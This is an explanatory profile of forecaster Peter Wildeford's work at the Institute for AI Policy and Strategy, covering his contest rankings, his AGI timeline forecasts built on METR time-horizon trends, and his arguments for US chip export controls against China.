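# Peter Wildeford's writing and forecasting during his time at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

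## Who Peter Wildeford is, what IAPS is and where he published

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster who writes about artificial intelligence and US policy on it. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI, and held senior posts there until early 2026. Before that he co-founded and jointly ran Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that launched IAPS. He published much of his writing from the IAPS years in The Power Law, a newsletter that also carries work by two IAPS researchers.

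A forecaster like Wildeford puts a probability on a specific future event, say a 30% chance that a bill becomes law by December, and lets other people check it afterwards. On the website Metaculus, people give such probabilities and are scored once the outcome is clear. Wildeford's record there is a large part of why people read him on AI. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, helps run a yearly contest on the site. In *Open Thread 419*, Alexander congratulated Wildeford on winning it and added that he often relies on Wildeford's blogging for his own geopolitical opinions.

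Four other terms come up often in his work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, though, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends heavily on which one the forecaster uses. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Export controls are government limits on sales to other countries, in this case of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

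### From data science to AI policy

Wildeford started in industry, where he spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer, according to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. He applied machine learning in healthcare, finance and logistics, according to his IAPS staff page, *Peter Wildeford*.

He and Marcus A. Davis co-founded Rethink Priorities and served as its joint chief executives from 2018. In that time it grew from a two-person research team to more than 60 staff, working on animal welfare, global health and development, and AI policy. Davis later became sole chief executive. In announcing the change, Rethink Priorities cited its prospects for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. Wildeford stayed on to work on AI projects and kept his post at IAPS, where his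 title was Chief Advisory Executive. The announcement is undated, but that title places it before the second half of 2025, when his role at IAPS changed.

He was still Chief Advisory Executive in October 2024, when Jenny Marron joined IAPS to run policy and engagement, having worked at the State Department and the White House National Security Council. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron* quotes him under that title. About a year later, Marron became executive director and Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* is also undated, but it appears in the institute's news list between an item on the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the review of 2025.

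According to that announcement, Marron was to lead the institute, Zoe Williams was to oversee daily operations as managing director, and Wildeford was to be responsible for long-term vision and strategic research priorities. So he had a say in what IAPS studied, but his title alone doesn't show that he wrote or agreed with any particular IAPS report.

There seems to be no public announcement of when he left IAPS, so the date has to be inferred from how others introduced him. He appeared on a live year-in-review podcast on 17 December 2025, and AI:AM's *Peter Wildeford* gives his affiliation as IAPS. The institute's review of 2025 calls him Chief Strategy Officer. By 29 April 2026 he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, according to that day's listing for Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026).

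The newsletter directory Reletter has an entry for *The Power Law* that shows a late-February post as 16 days old, which dates the entry to about the middle of March 2026. Wildeford's profile there still reads "I work at IAPS policy", which suggests that he moved between mid-March and late April. But profiles can be out of date, and IAPS's staff page still listed him as Chief Strategy Officer in June 2026, at least five weeks after he had taken the other post. The move can only be dated to between the end of December 2025 and 29 April 2026, probably towards the end of that period.

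His new employer, the AI Policy Network, is an advocacy and lobbying non-profit founded by Daniel Colson, who also founded the polling and research group AI Policy Institute. According to the MATS profile, it seeks bipartisan support for policies that prepare America for superintelligence. Wildeford says he leads policy development there, and he has offered to supervise MATS fellows on related projects. One would design a body to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and has subpoena power. Another would draft a government strategy for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft by hostile states. A third would produce a decision memo for a hypothetical president who has suddenly become worried about superintelligence and has called the heads of the AI companies to the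 White House. This work is for the AI Policy Network and doesn't count as IAPS output.

### What IAPS does and who pays for it

Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the institute as Rethink Priorities' creation. IAPS's version of the statement, which has the same title, mentions upcoming releases in 2024, which places the launch around the end of 2023. The institute's stated mission was to reduce risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI.

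IAPS began with three teams. The first worked on US standards, regulation and legislation, including how a government agency for advanced AI might operate and how its rules could keep up with the technology. The second worked on compute governance, studying how existing US export controls on chips were working and which changes to the rules or their enforcement were feasible. The third covered China and international agreements on AI. The teams wrote long research reports, as well as quick briefings when decision-makers needed them. Some of the work the institute produced under Wildeford is not public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that unpublished work was his.

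Rethink Priorities, an established charity, is the fiscal sponsor of IAPS. IAPS operates under the charity's legal and tax-exempt status, so it can receive donations and employ people without incorporating separately. According to IAPS's *Governance*, Rethink Priorities' operations department serves the institute, and the institute answers to Rethink Priorities' board of directors. The arrangement was still in place in May 2026. It also limits how much IAPS can lobby, because US law allows charities of this type to do only a modest amount. For a time, Wildeford was both joint chief executive of Rethink Priorities and a senior figure at IAPS.

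The institute describes itself as nonpartisan. It takes no money from for-profit organisations and refuses any funding that it believes might compromise its independence. It says its money comes only from non-profit philanthropic organisations and individual donors. The ban on corporate money is significant because the institute writes about chip sales and the regulation of AI companies, and the ban excludes both Nvidia and OpenAI. It does not cover individuals, so the institute must judge for itself whether to accept a gift from someone who has grown rich from AI shares.

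Two grants to IAPS from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, are on public record. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 in January 2024 for staff salaries, operating costs and the development of researchers, and a further $828,049 in April 2024 for the same purposes. It made both grants, which total about $3.74 million, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy is probably a better place to look for outside influence on IAPS than industry. The funder and the institute shared a concern about advanced AI from the start, which is an ordinary reason for a grant but means the money came from a sympathetic source.

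By the end of 2025 the institute was considerably larger. Its review of the year (IAPS, 2025) lists eight major reports, ten new staff and a fellowship class of 29 chosen from more than 5,600 applicants. The reports' topics included chip smuggling into China, the security of AI data centres, and "differential access", the idea of giving defenders earlier or better access than attackers to AI with strong hacking abilities. IAPS also reported that two bills in Congress drew on its research. The Chip Security Act drew on its work on verifying where chips are, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. The review credits all of this to IAPS or its researchers collectively, and names Wildeford only once, for a television appearance.

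The institute has kept publishing since he left. *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) sets out national security policies for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It came out on 14 May, two weeks after the podcast that gave Wildeford's new title. The publications listed beside IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* include a memo on distillation attacks, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

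### The Power Law and its three writers

Wildeford announced his newsletter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. He offered readers a "top forecaster" to help them follow the news, with analysis of AI, national security, innovation and emerging technology. By mid-March 2026 the newsletter had published 61 issues, all free to read. Its web address includes his name and most of its posts reflect his view of the world, so it is easy to treat everything in it as his.

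Reletter's entry lists three writers: Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald. IAPS listed Delaney, who has a background in maths, genetics and philosophy, as a research assistant. He notes in his newsletter profile that he speaks for himself. Grunewald was a senior researcher on the IAPS compute policy team. Readers are most likely to credit his posts to the wrong person, because they cover a subject Wildeford also writes about.

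In late September 2025, six of the eight latest posts on the front page of *The Power Law* were by Wildeford (Wildeford and Grunewald, 2025). They included a reaction to the release of GPT-5, an argument that the Chinese firms Z.ai and Huawei were not defeating US export controls, and a post on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. The other two, "Compute is a strategic resource" and "Explainer: How AI Chips Are Made", were Grunewald's.

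The first of these newsletter essays is also on IAPS's own site as *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. Grunewald compares compute with oil because it is valuable to economies and armies, scarce, and concentrated in few hands, which makes it possible to control. He cites estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Those figures support a case for export controls. Wildeford argues for such controls elsewhere, but the oil comparison is Grunewald's. Grunewald also answers the objection that scarcity makes Chinese companies more inventive, arguing that companies would be selling off their chips if having less compute were an advantage.

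Grunewald returned in early 2026 with a guest post on paying whistleblowers to report export violations, an idea similar to the proposal IAPS had already presented to Congress. By then he and other members of the compute policy team had started a blog, The Substrate. Wildeford also occasionally co-wrote posts, such as a quarterly planning template with Caroline Jeanmaire.

His own posts range well beyond AI. In January 2026 he wrote about what would follow the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Not all of his posts are forecasts. *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* is a policy argument about a dispute in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic a deadline to allow the military unrestricted use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wildeford agreed with the Pentagon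 in principle, since no one expects a missile manufacturer to choose the targets, but he objected to its methods. Hegseth had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally used against Chinese equipment, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Wildeford thought that other AI companies would conclude that they should stay off classified networks. He wrote that the Pentagon should end the contract if it disliked it, and that Congress should write the rules for military AI. The post gives no probabilities for how the dispute would end, which one commenter complained about, so it can't be scored the way Metaculus scores a forecast.

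### Other outlets, and an earlier name

Wildeford also posts on X and Bluesky, where his remarks are short and often react to the day's news. His older and longer writing is on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. His early posts there appear under the name Peter Hurford. He still has a LessWrong account in that name, with comments on AI as late as July 2025, when the model Grok 4 was released. Finding his full record requires searching for both names.

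On podcasts he was mostly a guest who explained forecasting. Robert de Neufville (2025), in *Telling the Future*, lists an episode with him on forecasting AI progress. Another episode, which also introduced him as from IAPS, was among the last projects of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was closing for lack of money (*AI Policy Weekly #77*). In April 2026 he appeared on the Future of Life Institute Podcast as the AI Policy Network's head of policy. He argued that AI is neither a financial bubble nor a "normal technology", meaning one that spreads slowly and changes society about as much as earlier inventions did. This episode is the easiest to mistake for one from his time at IAPS, because it also covered subjects he had written about there, including export controls, robotics and the point at which AI might out-forecast people.

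## Contest results and forecasts of AI progress

Wildeford's strongest credential is his first place out of 2,975 in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten/Metaculus contest. Entrants submit their forecasts early in the year, months before most of the events. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a write-up by another entrant, Entropic Thoughts, counts 32 yes/no questions that ended with a definite answer and discusses seven of them, including whether poverty would fall in Argentina, whether US inflation would slow and whether Donald Trump would fall out with Elon Musk. Of the seven, the one closest to AI was whether a rationalist, an effective altruist or an AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast.

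The same author says 4,557 people competed. One count may include people who answered too few questions to be ranked, but that is a guess, and the difference doesn't affect who came first.

Wildeford reportedly placed 20th, 12th and 12th in earlier editions of the contest. That fits Scott Alexander's remark on Astral Codex Ten that he "regularly makes the top 20 or so", which refers to this contest, not a world ranking. His other reported rankings are harder to trace. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as a top 50 forecaster on Metaculus in an interview while he was running Rethink Priorities. The author note on *Forecaster reacts* (2025), his post about a study of AI progress, puts him in the top 1% every year since 2022, but a reader on the discussion site Hacker News complained that it didn't name the platform. Polymarket (2025), a betting market for future events, called him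 the "#3 Top Forecaster" in an interview headline that September. That can't refer to the 2025 contest, which still had months to run. A Metaculus leaderboard is the most likely explanation, but this is unconfirmed.

### What the scores reward

Metaculus usually ranks tournament entrants by peer score, which compares each person's forecast with everyone else's on the same question. To calculate it, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average of the same figure for the other forecasters, and multiplies the result by 100. Alexander announced the winners without describing the scoring, so it is unconfirmed whether this contest used exactly this rule.

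Suppose everyone else says 70% and one person says 90%. If the event happens, that person earns 100 × ln(0.9/0.7), or about +25. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about −110. The 90% forecast gains points on average only if such events happen more than about 81% of the time. Someone who always copies the crowd scores roughly zero. To win, a forecaster has to disagree with others and be right, without being badly overconfident when wrong.

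The crowd's combined forecast in this contest was hard to beat, with a Brier score of 0.17. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Entropic Thoughts author scored 0.21 and came closer than the crowd on only 13 of the 32 questions, but still finished 218th.

One win can owe a lot to luck, though. With 32 questions, a few lucky bold forecasts can put someone ahead of hundreds of more careful people. The Entropic Thoughts author came 2nd of 838 in a quarterly tournament at the end of 2023 and 552nd of 709 in the next one. Repeated high places are much less likely to be luck. By chance alone, a person would have about a 1% chance of making the top 20 in a field of 2,000, and about a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so four years running. Even if the earlier fields were smaller, Wildeford's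 run of places is better evidence of skill than the win.

### The contest that was about AI

The AI Digest survey is a more direct test, because all its questions were about AI in 2025. Wildeford came 14th of 421, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the survey's organisers. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd. The organisers recruited entrants mainly through X and a newsletter. Most of his competitors had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

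The survey covered five benchmarks, four risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, company revenue and public concern. The organisers could not settle one of the risk questions because OpenAI dropped the category. For the other topics, the table gives the median forecasts of the whole group, not Wildeford's own.

| Question | When the survey opened | Group's median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
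| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

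The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

Wildeford's 14th place out of 421 is a good result, roughly the top 3%. But it is based on ten resolved questions from a single year, and the outcomes of several were correlated because a better model tends to raise every benchmark at once. The ranking also provides very little evidence about whose AGI date is right, since Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected them later.

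### Does the skill carry over to AGI?

Wildeford thinks a good part of forecasting skill applies across subjects. In a 2025 podcast interview he compared forecasting to football, where players practise, watch the recording and work on their mistakes. He said experts are usually better at breaking a question into parts, while practised forecasters are better at turning the parts into a number. For important questions he therefore likes to use a small panel that includes both. Each member forecasts alone, the group discusses the results, each member revises, and he takes a weighted average.

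The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose studies of forecasting Wildeford relies on, has been more cautious about general forecasting skill. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he described an active debate over whether learning to judge one kind of question, such as poker hands, makes people better at judging others, such as the effects of rising interest rates. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, its author gave little weight to the AGI estimates made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, because they had earned their reputations on near-term political events and their forecasts of computing power had turned out very wrong.

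That criticism applies to Wildeford in part. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists his specialisms as geopolitics and elections, and his best result came in a contest dominated by such questions. The football comparison also doesn't hold for AGI, because contest entrants get dozens of results a year to learn from, while nobody has yet seen an AGI forecast resolve and used the result to improve. But unlike most of the superforecasters of 2022, he follows AI for a living and has one good score on AI questions.

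### "Nothing ever happens"

The headline of the Polymarket interview sums up his method as "Nothing Ever Happens", an internet joke about dramatic predictions that don't come true. He starts from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and favours the status quo unless he sees a specific reason to expect a change.

One question in the 2025 contest shows why this works. It asked whether any of five large technology companies would be accepting cryptocurrency by the end of the year. The Entropic Thoughts author reasoned that even if 5% of big technology companies started accepting it, there was only about a 23% chance that any of those five would. The crowd's forecast implied that nearly one in five companies would start. The author beat the crowd comfortably on that question but did badly on one about Argentine poverty, having assumed that living standards rarely change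 much within a year.

Favouring the status quo isn't enough to win, either. About 73% of Polymarket's questions resolve "No", according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, yet a trading bot that always bets "No" has been losing money. Other traders know the base rate too. If "No" costs 80 cents and pays a dollar 73% of the time, the buyer loses about seven cents a bet on average. Wildeford starts from the status quo, but he said in the podcast interview that some of his best forecasts came from noticing something the conventional wisdom had missed.

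For AI, the status quo could mean that next year's models will be about as good as this year's, or that models will keep improving at the same rate. Because AI's abilities double every few months, these two assumptions soon lead to very different forecasts. In the survey, public concern about technology barely moved, so people who expected little change were right. On Cybench, some entrants went wrong by not extending the existing trend. Revenue grew faster than even the trend implied. Many entrants assumed it would grow two or three times a year, but the real figure was closer to five. A forecaster who uses "nothing ever happens" for AI has to apply it to the rate of improvement, and even that may be too conservative when the rate itself is rising.

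### The 2030 forecast

Wildeford's most detailed AI forecast from his IAPS years started from such a trend. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method. The best models in March 2025 had time horizons of about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

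A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is a little over seven doublings from one hour. At seven months each, those doublings take about 52 months and end in mid-2029. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* quotes METR's own range for a one-month horizon, which ran from late 2028 to early 2031.

In *Forecaster reacts*, which readers were discussing by 22 April 2025, Wildeford accepted the trend but did not treat a month-long software horizon as AGI. He argued that "software engineering skills overestimate total progress on AGI". Programs can be tested automatically, so a model in training gets thousands of quick corrections, while most real work is messier and gives little feedback. His example in the podcast interview was the interview itself, since he wouldn't know whether it had gone badly until it was too late to fix. He then tried to adjust METR's software results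 for those differences and estimate a range of dates for AI that could automate work in general. His median was 2030, and he gave 2027 a probability of less than 10%.

The discount for other kinds of work can affect a forecast as much as the trend does. About nine months after the METR paper, one of its main authors reported for METR that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Closing that gap takes between five and seven more doublings, or three to four years at one doubling every seven months.

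Hacker News readers objected from both directions. One thought Wildeford had missed why other forecasters care so much about software. AI that writes good code speeds up AI research, so it could quickly improve AI's other skills even if it can't yet make sense of a child's drawing. Wildeford did describe this kind of runaway feedback loop in the podcast interview as one of the futures he took seriously. Another reader called forecasters "grifters" who can't tell an exponential curve from the lower half of an S-shaped one.

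The rude objection has some merit. Wildeford later said that his forecast didn't include enough uncertainty about the type of curve. The METR author illustrates how much this can matter with a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Changing one of the model's assumptions about how the curve bends can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

AI 2027 describes, month by month, how superintelligence might arrive in 2027. Wildeford praised it as careful work, but pointed out that a story made of many claims, each depending on the one before, is very unlikely to come true as written. He also said flatly in 2025 that AGI would not arrive in 2027, which is best read as shorthand for his estimate that the chance was under 10%.

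Median forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of experts whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of jobs. Wildeford's date of 2030 was early, since it was for something close to general automation of work. Metaculus forecasters, using a four-part definition, gave a median of 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports later dates from that spring for when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

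### GPT-5 and a later date

Wildeford treated GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a modest gain in intelligence that would matter more to ordinary users than to people who already had the best models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly described progress that year as somewhat faster than before but without any very large jump, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024.

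Earlier in the year Wildeford had named two signs to watch for by December. One was AI agents becoming useful for everyday chores such as booking hotels, which he thought plausible, and the other was models still improving quickly at maths and science. If neither happened, he would expect AI's effects on jobs to take decades instead of years. Models clearly did keep improving quickly at maths, as the FrontierMath scores show. Scores for simple computer use nearly tripled, but nobody can score the sign about agents because he never set a threshold for "useful" or gave a probability.

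Between 2025 and 2026 he moved his AGI date later, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks such changes. It lists the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and two AI 2027 authors as doing the same. FutureSearch rounds its dates, so his change could have come as late as January 2026. Because of this change, 2030 is not a reliable statement of his view when he left IAPS.

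The timing was unlucky, because everyone in the FutureSearch comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the researcher who had found no big jump in 2025 wrote that several new models in a row had exceeded expectations. He now estimated the 2025 doubling time at about three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

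Even Cotra, who had finished above Wildeford in the AI Digest survey, underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

### Against METR's November 2026 figures

On 20 November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by then. METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and its estimates have wide margins of error. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than 20. Still, a nearly fourfold difference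 is hard to explain by measurement alone, and the seven-month trend that Wildeford started from was too slow.

If the new rate holds, models will reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, more than a year before the early end of METR's 2025 range. The five to seven doublings allowed for messier work would take about two years instead of three or four. METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, the kind of work Wildeford expected to hold them back. This evidence suggests that his original forecast of 2030 was better than his later revision, though even 2030 may be too late.

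None of this settles the AGI forecasts. His statement about 2027 can't resolve in his favour until the end of that year. A month-long horizon in September 2027 wouldn't prove it wrong, since the measure only requires AI to succeed half the time on self-contained tasks. The METR author notes that some jobs need 98% reliability before they are worth automating, and that most human projects lasting months require working with other people. The 2030 median leaves a 50% chance on each side, so no single arrival date could refute it. The fair test will be whether he gave the actual year more probability than other forecasters did, which is what a peer score compares.

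One of his AI forecasts may resolve sooner. In 2021 he wrote a Metaculus question on when an AI program would be better than people at forecasting on the site. By 2025 the community gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2031, and he said he would probably agree. In the contest he won that year, bots placed 9th and 11th. Alexander reported the result on Astral Codex Ten and cited research suggesting that bots would overtake people in late 2026.

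## Arguments on chip exports, competition with China and superintelligence

Wildeford's policy views follow from his forecasts. If AI may be able to automate most work by around 2030, it matters who has chips now, because a company needs only a year or two to install new ones and train a model on them. He wants the United States to keep its lead over China in computing power, and he has defended chip controls as a way to make a joint pause in AI development possible. He also opposes a government crash programme to build AGI and thinks superintelligence could be very dangerous, and it isn't obvious that all of these positions are consistent.

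### The case for export controls

In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license exports to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia already had permission to sell there. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *alesziegler's quick takes* defended the change. It argued that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an international pause, and that chip controls damage the trust between Washington and Beijing that a pause requires.

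Wildeford makes his clearest case for export controls in his reply. He wrote that the United States had loosened them "late last year", so the comment is from 2026, probably early in the year, when he was still at IAPS or had recently left.

Wildeford first argued that the United States won't get China to agree to a joint pause by giving away its main strategic advantage beforehand, since countries give up weapons as part of a treaty. His critic answered that the US already has plenty of leverage over China but lacks trust. The critic added that President Biden had no plan for a joint pause when he imposed the controls, and that Trump has even less interest in one.

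Leverage may well be necessary for a pause, as Wildeford says, but a government can easily use it for something else. The H20 is a good example. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the chip in mid-2025, it presented the decision as leverage in bargaining with China, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. The wider dispute was about matters such as licences for critical raw materials, not AI safety.

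He then argued that China would accept a pause only if the alternative were "a race they're losing". *America is still beating China*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, also argues that Beijing is much more likely to cooperate on safety if US capabilities are comfortably ahead. alesziegler later raised the best objection, that China is unlikely to accept a subordinate position in AI at all. Its government teaches that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century because it was technologically backward. It has also watched China go from being behind in almost everything in 1990 to leading in many fields, so it has reason to think that it can catch up again. A losing country might still accept some deals, but this suggests that China would insist on an equal ceiling, which a pause that froze both countries where they stand today would not provide.

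His next premise was that equal access to compute would put China in a great position to race and leave it no reason to stop. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes how important chips are. It argues that smugglers get around the rules through third countries, and that developers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more hardware, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It also argues that countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies, which often takes only small models.

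DeepSeek is weaker evidence against export controls than it looks. It trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, most of which American rules allowed Chinese companies to buy at the time, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Better algorithms also help American companies, which can use them on larger machines. Chatham House wants to add to the controls rather than drop them, with limits on access to powerful models and checks on who rents computing power through the cloud. Wildeford's argument doesn't rule out these additions.

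A related objection is that the controls created Nvidia's Chinese rival. Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts that Huawei developed its own technology after Washington cut it off from American technology, and in 2023 released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. According to a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, Chinese cities now subsidise companies' computing costs by an amount that depends on where the chips come from. The controls surely helped Huawei find customers, because companies that couldn't buy from Nvidia needed another supplier.

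But easing the controls now probably wouldn't reverse that. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that Beijing knows Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, so it will keep supporting its own chipmakers whatever the current rules are. If so, stricter controls add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency while still slowing its AI development.

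Wildeford made a similar point about diplomacy. The US has restricted chip sales since October 2022, and he thinks the main diplomatic damage is already done. If the controls end, he argued, China will get the chips but won't forgive everything. His critic replied that ending a hostile act still does less harm to trust than continuing it, and compared the controls with Trump's tariffs, noting that markets fell when Trump imposed them and partly recovered when he partly withdrew them.

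The cost also seems to recur. Rhodium Group saw the return of the H20 as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure had worked, including pressure over raw materials and anti-monopoly investigations. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely in foreign data centres. Each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to retaliate, so Wildeford's weakest premise is that the cost is "already paid".

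Finally, he argued that the controls were not unusual, because countries routinely refuse to sell their rivals fighter jets, satellite parts and nuclear technology. His critic thought that chips were more like steel or oil, which both armies and civilians need, and that an oil embargo is a hostile act. Grunewald had used the same comparison with oil to argue for controls.

Wildeford defends the chip controls both as normal and as leverage, and history partly supports him. Governments have long kept shared lists of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and restricted their export. But they usually did so jointly with allies, and they never treated controls as bargaining chips, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Chip controls may be becoming normal, though. By July 2026 Chinese regulators were discussing tighter export controls of their own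 on AI models and chips, according to Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast*.

These arguments matter much less if superintelligence is a long way off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that progress had plateaued and that strict controls would cost American companies the world's largest chip market for little benefit. The plateau claim is now out of date, because METR measured an acceleration in 2026. The commercial cost remains, but it matters less if very powerful AI is only a few years away.

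### Z.ai, Huawei and the evidence from 2026

Wildeford had defended the controls in a more specific dispute the year before. On 6 August 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an op-ed by Aaron Ginn, who argued that GLM-4.5, a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed that the controls were failing. The same day, Wildeford published a post in *The Power Law* called "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls". He warned in the subtitle that loosening restrictions would "surrender America's technological advantage". The post contradicted Ginn's argument, though it may not have been a direct response to it.

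Ginn wanted Nvidia to sell more chips abroad, and wrote that each one was "a new point on the board for American software and values". The usual version of this argument is that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia's software won't switch to Huawei. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), which replied to Ginn four days later, called the controls a "speed bump" and not a brick wall. It said that Xi Jinping had backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before the US restricted its sales, and that DeepSeek's founder had named chip controls as his company's biggest constraint.

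In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, Miller (2025) proposed judging the controls by the quality of China's models, its ability to make chips and its share of the AI infrastructure market. These tests are sensible, and Ginn's and Wildeford's arguments fare differently on them.

Ginn has the stronger argument on models. Z.ai says it trained its GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei chips with no Nvidia hardware at any stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon*. The US put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, but GLM-5.2 still scored 81 on a test of command-line work, compared with 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 74 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

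Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American companies had lost the lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Lohn said even large American firms were using Chinese ones. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, which was within one generation of the best American models on independent measures, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

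UnHerd (2026) described a Z.ai model that could rival leading American systems at finding security bugs, but said Chinese models were still behind in broader abilities such as working autonomously. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported in June that the gap with American models was closing and that Chinese models were much cheaper.

The evidence on chips favours Wildeford. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. In *AI American Dream*, Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. With a five- to eightfold gap, Z.ai's 100,000 Huawei chips, an older model, had no more power than 12,500 to 20,000 of Nvidia's best.

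The "all-Huawei" hardware may also not be entirely Chinese. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei violated the controls by using shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor, from Taiwan's TSMC. Nobody outside the companies can say how many ended up in Z.ai's machines. If many did, GLM-5 is better evidence of weak enforcement than of China's ability to make its own chips.

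Ginn's proposal fared badly in practice. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but the Chinese government still hadn't approved the imports by June 2026, according to Perry World House. Nvidia can't make Chinese developers dependent on its chips if Beijing won't let them import the chips.

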